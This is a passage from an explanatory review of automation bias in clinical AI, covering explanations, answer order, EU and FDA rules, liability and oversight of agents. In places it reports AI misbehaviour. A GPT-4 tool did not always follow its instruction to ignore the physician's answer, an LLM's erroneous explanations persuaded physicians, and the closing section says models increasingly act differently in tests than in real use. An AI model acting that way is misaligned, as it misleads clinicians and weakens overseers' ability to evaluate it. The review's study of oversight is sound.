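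Clinicians under time pressure may have good reason to rely more on an accurate tool. In one study that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, a time limit lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy when they worked alone, but with AI advice they did as well as clinicians without the limit. However, hurried clinicians also have less time to notice when the advice is wrong.

### Training and accountability

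The 2012 review's sources conflict on whether training works. Some found that it helped people recognize a system's errors, particularly wrong instructions, while a 2001 aviation study by Mosier and colleagues implied that it had no effect. *Check the box!*, a paper on hiring software, describes a flight simulation in which people did better after learning about automation bias and being encouraged to verify the system. In the same simulation, crews were as prone to the bias as people working alone.

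Lyell and colleagues noted that exposure to automation failures, training about the bias and prompts to verify had all done little to reduce it. In the 2026 review, educational interventions did not change clinicians' trust in AI, and studies of AI knowledge found that it either did not improve performance or made it worse. Qazi's trial included only AI-trained physicians, so it can't show whether the training helped.

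Training is therefore unproven, and a course that mostly shows clinicians examples of AI failures might make them reject more correct advice as well as more wrong advice. A course on where a particular tool tends to fail would be more likely to reduce acceptance of wrong advice alone, but it would need good information about those failures.

Studies cited in the 2012 review also found mixed effects of accountability. In two studies, making people accountable for their decisions increased vigilance and reduced automation bias. In a third, a 1997 aviation experiment, accountability imposed by the researchers made no difference, but participants who felt accountable made fewer errors. Conscientious people may both feel more responsible and check more, so this last result doesn't show that a sense of responsibility can be created from outside.

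Automation bias may also depend on what people are accountable for. According to *Check the box!*, the bias fell in flight simulations when participants were responsible for overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. A hospital that holds doctors responsible for every departure from the computer's advice would instead encourage them to follow it. In principle, accountability for accuracy should lead clinicians to check the advice more rather than distrust all of it, but none of these experiments shows that this happens in a clinic.

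### How the advice appears

In Berner and colleagues' study of Quick Medical Reference, residents were more likely to follow wrong advice when it was displayed prominently. Displaying advice less prominently would therefore reduce automation bias, but probably by making all advice easier to overlook. In a separate experiment on complacency, moving a monitoring task to the center of the screen made no difference.

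Sarter's 2001 experiment also suggested that people over-rely less on a display that describes the situation than on one that tells them what to do. An instruction such as "give a blood thinner" makes the treatment decision for the clinician, while "possible atrial fibrillation" leaves it to them. Jackson and colleagues found one study that compared the two styles for AI advice, and clinicians agreed with instructions more often than with neutral information. That suggests neutral wording lowers acceptance of correct advice as well as wrong advice. It may still be worthwhile for a treatment decision in which a false alarm could lead to an invasive procedure.

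Showing clinicians the system's confidence in each case is more likely to make them selective about which advice they follow, because they can accept high-confidence advice and check the rest more carefully. In a 2006 experiment by McGuirl, people relied on a system more appropriately when they saw a confidence level for each piece of advice than when they saw one fixed figure.

Showing a tool's confidence only helps if that confidence is accurate. Even then, clinicians may check less. If a tool reports 95% confidence in 100 cases and is right in 95, they have good reason to trust it but may miss the five errors. One study in the 2026 review found a similar problem. Showing the AI's certainty improved diagnostic performance overall, but performance fell when the AI was highly certain. The review included only two studies of certainty, so the remedy is promising but far from established.

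### Explanations

Designers often add explanations so that clinicians can judge the advice for themselves. An explanation might be a heat map showing which parts of an image influenced the AI, or a paragraph of reasoning. The 2012 review suggested that explanations could help, based on one experiment in which people relied on a system more appropriately when they knew how it reached its answers.

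Results since then have been mixed. Of the 13 studies in the 2026 review that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In two of the five positive studies, explanations also made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

An explanation can improve performance without helping anyone judge the advice. Suppose a clinician and a tool disagree in 100 cases, and one of them is right each time. Now suppose an explanation raises acceptance of the tool's advice from 50% to 60%, whether the advice is right or wrong:

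| Cases in which the tool is right | Right answers gained | Right answers lost | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 8 | 2 | +6 |
| 50 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 20 | 2 | 8 | −6 |

The explanation has made the clinician trust the tool more without making them better at telling when it is wrong. Whether a study found a benefit, no effect or harm would then depend on how often its tool was right. Differences in the tools' accuracy could partly explain why the 13 studies conflict.

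A study that uses only correct advice can't show whether clinicians follow wrong advice. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, explanations improved accuracy, but the researchers tested only cases with correct advice. Even then, the gain from explanations can be small. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, a further gain that could be due to chance.

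Explanations can make wrong advice more persuasive because they usually come from the same system as the advice. For example, a tool that wrongly diagnoses heart failure might cite the patient's breathlessness and swollen legs, which could both be real, but omit the fever and cough that suggest pneumonia. A clinician who reads this explanation may feel they have checked the diagnosis when they have seen only the evidence for it.

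In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations could help clinicians recognize a badly flawed AI tool. Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states each assessed nine written cases for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. According to MDedge, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. Some predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately made systematically biased.

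Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw the standard model's predictions with explanations, and fell by 11.3 points when they saw the biased predictions. Explanations did not prevent the harm, even when they revealed the model's flaw. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes explanations that highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

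This experiment shows that explanations failed to protect clinicians from wrong advice, but it does not show that they made the advice more convincing. A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but the clinician must still work out whether those parts justify the diagnosis. A clinician who sees a highlighted bone on a chest X-ray may not realize that the model is relying on the patient's age, and may even assume that it has detected something they missed.

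Newer tools explain their advice in fluent prose, which is easier to follow but can also be more convincing. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with its diagnoses, even though the explanations contained significant errors. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues in which lay participants showed more automation bias when given explanations written by language models, while experienced physicians were more resistant to incorrect advice.

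Physicians also tend to be more willing to act on an answer when they approve of the reasoning behind it. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians compared the outputs of several AI systems, including GPT-o3. They ranked GPT-o3's answer as the one they would rely on most in 153 of the 265 cases where they preferred its visible reasoning, but in only one of the 50 where they rejected that reasoning. In 49 cases, however, the answer they ranked highest was wrong. Similarly, physicians resisted CORA's wrong advice far less often when a cited source seemed to support it.

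Explanations sometimes help people catch errors, and two studies in the 2026 review found that clinicians trusted wrong advice less when they saw its explanation. Errors are probably easiest to catch when the explanation includes a specific claim the clinician can check. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues describe a participant who noticed that the AI had wrongly described the patient as having a fever. The recorded temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F, and the AI withdrew the claim when challenged.

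### Answering before seeing the advice

Clinicians could also commit to an answer before they see the computer's. This would keep the advice from influencing their first assessment, but they might then stick with their answer even when the advice is better. Only one study in the 2026 review compared the two orders, and clinicians in that study performed better when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own assessment.

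Everett and colleagues tested both orders with 70 US physicians and a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with the physician's. One group saw the AI's analysis first. The other group first answered using conventional resources such as Google and medical databases, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers. Each physician worked through up to six written cases in an hour.

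Clinicians who used the AI first scored 85% on average. Those who answered on their own first averaged 75%, then 82% after using the AI. The AI-first group's 3-point lead could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most for treatment, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

This doesn't show that seeing the AI first protects clinicians from its mistakes. The AI alone scored higher than physicians without it, so a group that accepted more of its advice, right or wrong, would also tend to score higher. The researchers did not plant errors or measure resistance to wrong advice. The groups also differed in more than order, because the comparison of the physician's and the AI's reasoning appeared automatically when the AI came second but was optional when it came first.

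In the AI-second group, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after physicians saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12, so committing to an answer did not stop them from changing it. Küper's dermatologists and the physicians who used CORA also answered before seeing the advice, yet CORA's users adopted correct advice far more often, a difference that the order alone can't explain. Answering first may well lower acceptance of all advice, but there is no good evidence that it lowers acceptance of wrong advice only.

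Everett and colleagues also found that the physician's diagnoses could influence the AI's. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list in 48% of AI-second cases, but in only 3% of AI-first cases. The AI had instructions to disregard the physician's answer but did not always do so. When it doesn't, agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right. A safer design would record the physician's answer but withhold it from the AI until it had finished its own analysis.

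## What the findings mean for human oversight of AI

Laws and hospital policies often deal with AI errors by leaving the final decision to a clinician. This protects patients only if the clinician can notice an error, has time to look for one and is free to reject the computer's advice.

To notice an error, a clinician usually has to know the right answer independently and then stick to it. The share of a tool's errors that a clinician catches is therefore roughly

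share caught = (share of those cases the clinician gets right alone) × (resistance to wrong advice).

Physicians using CORA, the dermatology tool, caught about 34% of its errors. They could diagnose 52% of those cases correctly on their own, and they resisted the wrong advice in 65% of that group. Pathologists caught at most 27 of PulmoFoundation's 120 errors (23%), mostly because they also got the cases they missed wrong on their own. Even with perfect resistance to wrong advice, clinicians would have caught only 52% of CORA's errors and at most 33% of PulmoFoundation's, because eliminating automation bias doesn't help when they don't know the answer.

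Clinicians have little time to check AI advice, partly because hospitals adopt AI to save work. A full independent check of every case would undo much of that saving. But more time doesn't guarantee checking, since the students in Lyell's prescribing experiment could look up every drug and often didn't.

Clinicians who are formally free to disagree with an AI system can also find it hard to do so in practice. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department whose guidelines require the use of an AI system for patients with chest pain. The doctor believes the system is more accurate than the average cardiologist. It reports a 76% chance of one condition, and the doctor treats the patient for it, but the patient has a rarer condition that makes the treatment dangerous. They suggest that overruling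 the system may feel like overruling a senior colleague on the phone. Following it was also reasonable. If its percentages are accurate, 24 of every 100 patients with this result have something else, and the doctor may have no way to tell which ones.

### What the rules ask

The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need an outside safety assessment. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the company that provides such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also help them stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output, which the Act calls automation bias.

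The results from Lyell's forewarned students suggest that awareness alone is a weak safeguard. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act's division of responsibility doesn't match the causes of automation bias. A provider can recommend safeguards to a hospital, but the hospital decides how many cases each doctor has to review and how quickly.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although there are exceptions for policing and border control. The article has no equivalent rule for a diagnosis.

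None of these requirements applies to medical devices yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since July, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. They apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists separately, such as emergency patient triage. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

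The regulation weakened some duties as well as delaying them. Organizations must now support their staff's "AI literacy" but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where other product laws protect people at least as well as the Act does. The Commission can limit the Act's requirements, including Article 14, in those areas.

The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* describes a December 2025 Commission proposal to exempt medical devices from the high-risk requirements altogether through a separate revision of medical device law. In May 2026, Parliament and the Council agreed to keep medical devices fully under the Act, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*. The device law revision is still pending, and Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos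 de productos* (2026) reports that Parliament will vote on it in December.

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check advice helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software. The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version from 6 January. It is not legally binding, but it explains how the FDA applies four legal criteria that software must meet to avoid regulation as a medical device. Software that analyzes medical images or ECG tracings fails the first criterion, so the mammography and ECG tools in the earlier experiments would count as devices.

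The fourth criterion is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendation itself. The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what information the software uses, how it works and how well it performed in testing. The software should also show when patient data are missing or unexpected.

The FDA cites automation bias to explain why software for urgent decisions fails this criterion. It considers the bias stronger when users have no time to weigh other information. For example, it doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for certain software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease, but it does regulate software that predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours.

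*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, notes that the January revision of the FDA's guidance moved the discussion of automation bias to the fourth criterion. The FDA still supports that discussion with a single 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference. Later experiments on time pressure have had mixed results, but excluding time-critical decisions still makes sense because a clinician with no time can't check the advice.

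For less urgent decisions, the FDA's approach depends on clinicians using the information they receive. CORA's physicians could read its sources, but they gave up most of their right answers when a source seemed to support the wrong one. The FDA also now tolerates some software that gives a single recommendation, such as one antibiotic, when only one option is clinically appropriate, which leaves the clinician no alternatives to compare. The FDA says developers may sometimes need usability tests, which would be more informative if they included wrong recommendations.

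### Whether a duty to oversee makes care safer

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight expected of them. Requiring oversight can then make matters worse, because it makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt and shifts blame from those who built or bought the system to the person using it. Johannes Walter, an economics researcher, similarly complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea".

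The clinical evidence supports part of this argument. Clinicians who catch a quarter or a third of a tool's errors provide some protection, but far less than "a doctor checks every result" suggests. That may still be enough if the tool is accurate. In the MASAI trial, radiologists found more cancers with AI support than with standard double reading, though the trial didn't measure how many of the AI's mistakes they caught. It matters most to patients that the clinician and the tool together do better than usual care.

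Oversight can therefore work if someone designs it for a particular task and tests it. Green similarly proposes that government agencies should have to show evidence that the oversight they propose works before they adopt an algorithm. Sánchez also concludes that an accurate model doesn't guarantee a benefit and that researchers should measure clinicians' performance with and without AI.

Measuring how many errors clinicians catch is harder than measuring overall accuracy. If a tool is wrong in 2% of cases, a hospital that audits 1,000 cases will find about 20 errors. If clinicians caught 7 of the 20, the estimated catch rate would be 35%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 18% to 57%. The hospital could get a more precise figure by planting errors in training cases, but clinicians might check those more carefully than real ones.

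### Loss of unaided skill

Clinicians who use AI routinely may become less able to recognize its mistakes. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. After a period of routine AI use, doctors found adenomas in 22.4% of examinations done without AI, down from 28.4% before.

This was a before-and-after study, so other changes between the two periods, such as a different mix of patients, could explain some or all of the fall. Researchers would need a similar group of doctors who never used AI to separate its effect from those changes. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs further testing. His conclusion about skill loss rests on this one study, even though his literature search ran until August 2026.

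The possible loss is smaller than the gains from AI in two randomized trials, where adenoma detection rose from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. If AI caused the whole six-point fall and the smaller gain of about nine points lasted, a hospital that used AI in more than about 40% of colonoscopies would still find more adenomas overall. This figure is only a rough guide because the trials took place in different settings.

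For oversight, however, the loss could matter even if AI is always available. In the colonoscopy study, doctors' detection rate without AI fell by about a fifth in relative terms. If physicians' unaided accuracy on the cases that CORA got wrong fell by the same proportion, from 52% to 41%, they would catch 27% of its errors instead of 34%, even if they resisted wrong advice as well as before. No one has tested this directly. The colonoscopy study measured what doctors found without AI, not how often they noticed its mistakes.

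### Liability

Fear of a lawsuit may discourage doctors from disagreeing with AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes mock-jury experiments that Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published in *NEJM AI*. The jurors considered simulated lawsuits against radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When AI had flagged the abnormality and the radiologist disagreed, jurors sided with the plaintiff 72.9% of the time in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case.

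Jurors sided with the plaintiff less often when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. Bettelheim doesn't give those rates, so the two percentages don't show how large the effect was. Jurors were also less likely to rule against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate, perhaps because they realized that doctors have to dismiss many false alarms.

In both cases the AI was right, and a jury may reasonably see an ignored warning as a sign of carelessness. But patients rarely sue over a false alarm that a radiologist correctly dismissed, so courts mostly see the disagreements in which the doctor was wrong. The legally safest response for the doctor is to order another test whenever the AI flags something. Bernstein worries that this would raise costs and cause patients needless anxiety. Doctors also have less reason to look for problems the AI has missed, since a radiologist may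 be easier to defend if the AI missed the same cancer.

According to Bettelheim, Johns Hopkins researchers found that people consistently held physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. This finding fits Green's concern about blame, but real juries may behave differently, and courts have set few precedents on AI and malpractice.

In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Holm and colleagues instead favor no-fault compensation. New Zealand has such a scheme, under which patients receive payments for unexpected treatment injuries without having to prove that anyone made a mistake, but can't sue for damages. This would remove one reason for clinicians to follow AI advice, the fear of being sued, although critics object that no-fault compensation costs more and weakens the incentive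 to avoid errors.

Courts could also focus on whether doctors checked the advice properly, whether or not they agreed with it. This would fit the aviation evidence that holding people accountable for accurate decisions reduces automation bias. Bernstein and colleagues found that double-checking AI results could reduce a doctor's malpractice risk, but doctors can only do this if they have enough time.

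### From medicine to other AI systems

AI safety researchers study whether people can supervise systems much more capable and independent than today's clinical tools. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) discusses over-reliance on AI as a risk to human autonomy, separately from the risk that people lose control of an AI system. These risks are related because people who routinely accept an AI's output are less likely to notice when it starts doing something they don't want.

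Several of the clinical findings probably apply to other kinds of AI. A programmer who reviews AI-written code may see hundreds of good changes before a harmful one, much like a doctor who gets used to ECG printouts being correct. The AI can also explain a bad change fluently and plausibly. Finding the fault may take almost as long as writing the code. In an experiment cited by Bengio and colleagues, people corrected fewer AI errors when doing so took extra effort.

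In other respects, medicine may be an unusually favorable case for human oversight. Clinicians have years of training in the task and can often reach the right answer without the tool. If an AI system is far more capable than its supervisor, the supervisor will get few of the difficult cases right alone and will catch only a small share of the system's errors, however skeptical they are.

Patient outcomes also eventually reveal some mistakes in medicine. For example, researchers can compare screening methods by counting the cancers diagnosed between screening rounds. When the advice concerns a company's strategy or a government policy, nobody may ever learn whether the alternative would have been better.

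A clinician also usually judges one recommendation at a time, while an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, may take hundreds of steps before anyone looks at the result. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps and each has an independent 1% chance of containing a serious error. The chance of at least one serious error is 87%. If a reviewer catches a third of the errors, about the same share as CORA's physicians did, the chance that at least one gets through is still 74%.

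The errors in the clinical experiments were either accidental or planted by researchers. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, which makes safety testing less reliable. A supervisor's record of catching accidental errors may therefore be a poor guide to how well they would catch a system that behaves differently outside tests.

Supervisors outside medicine have some advantages. A programmer can run automated tests on new code, try it on a copy of the system and undo a bad change, whereas a doctor can't undo an unnecessary operation. These checks can catch errors without the programmer having to spot them by reading the code, but only the kinds of failure someone thought to test for.
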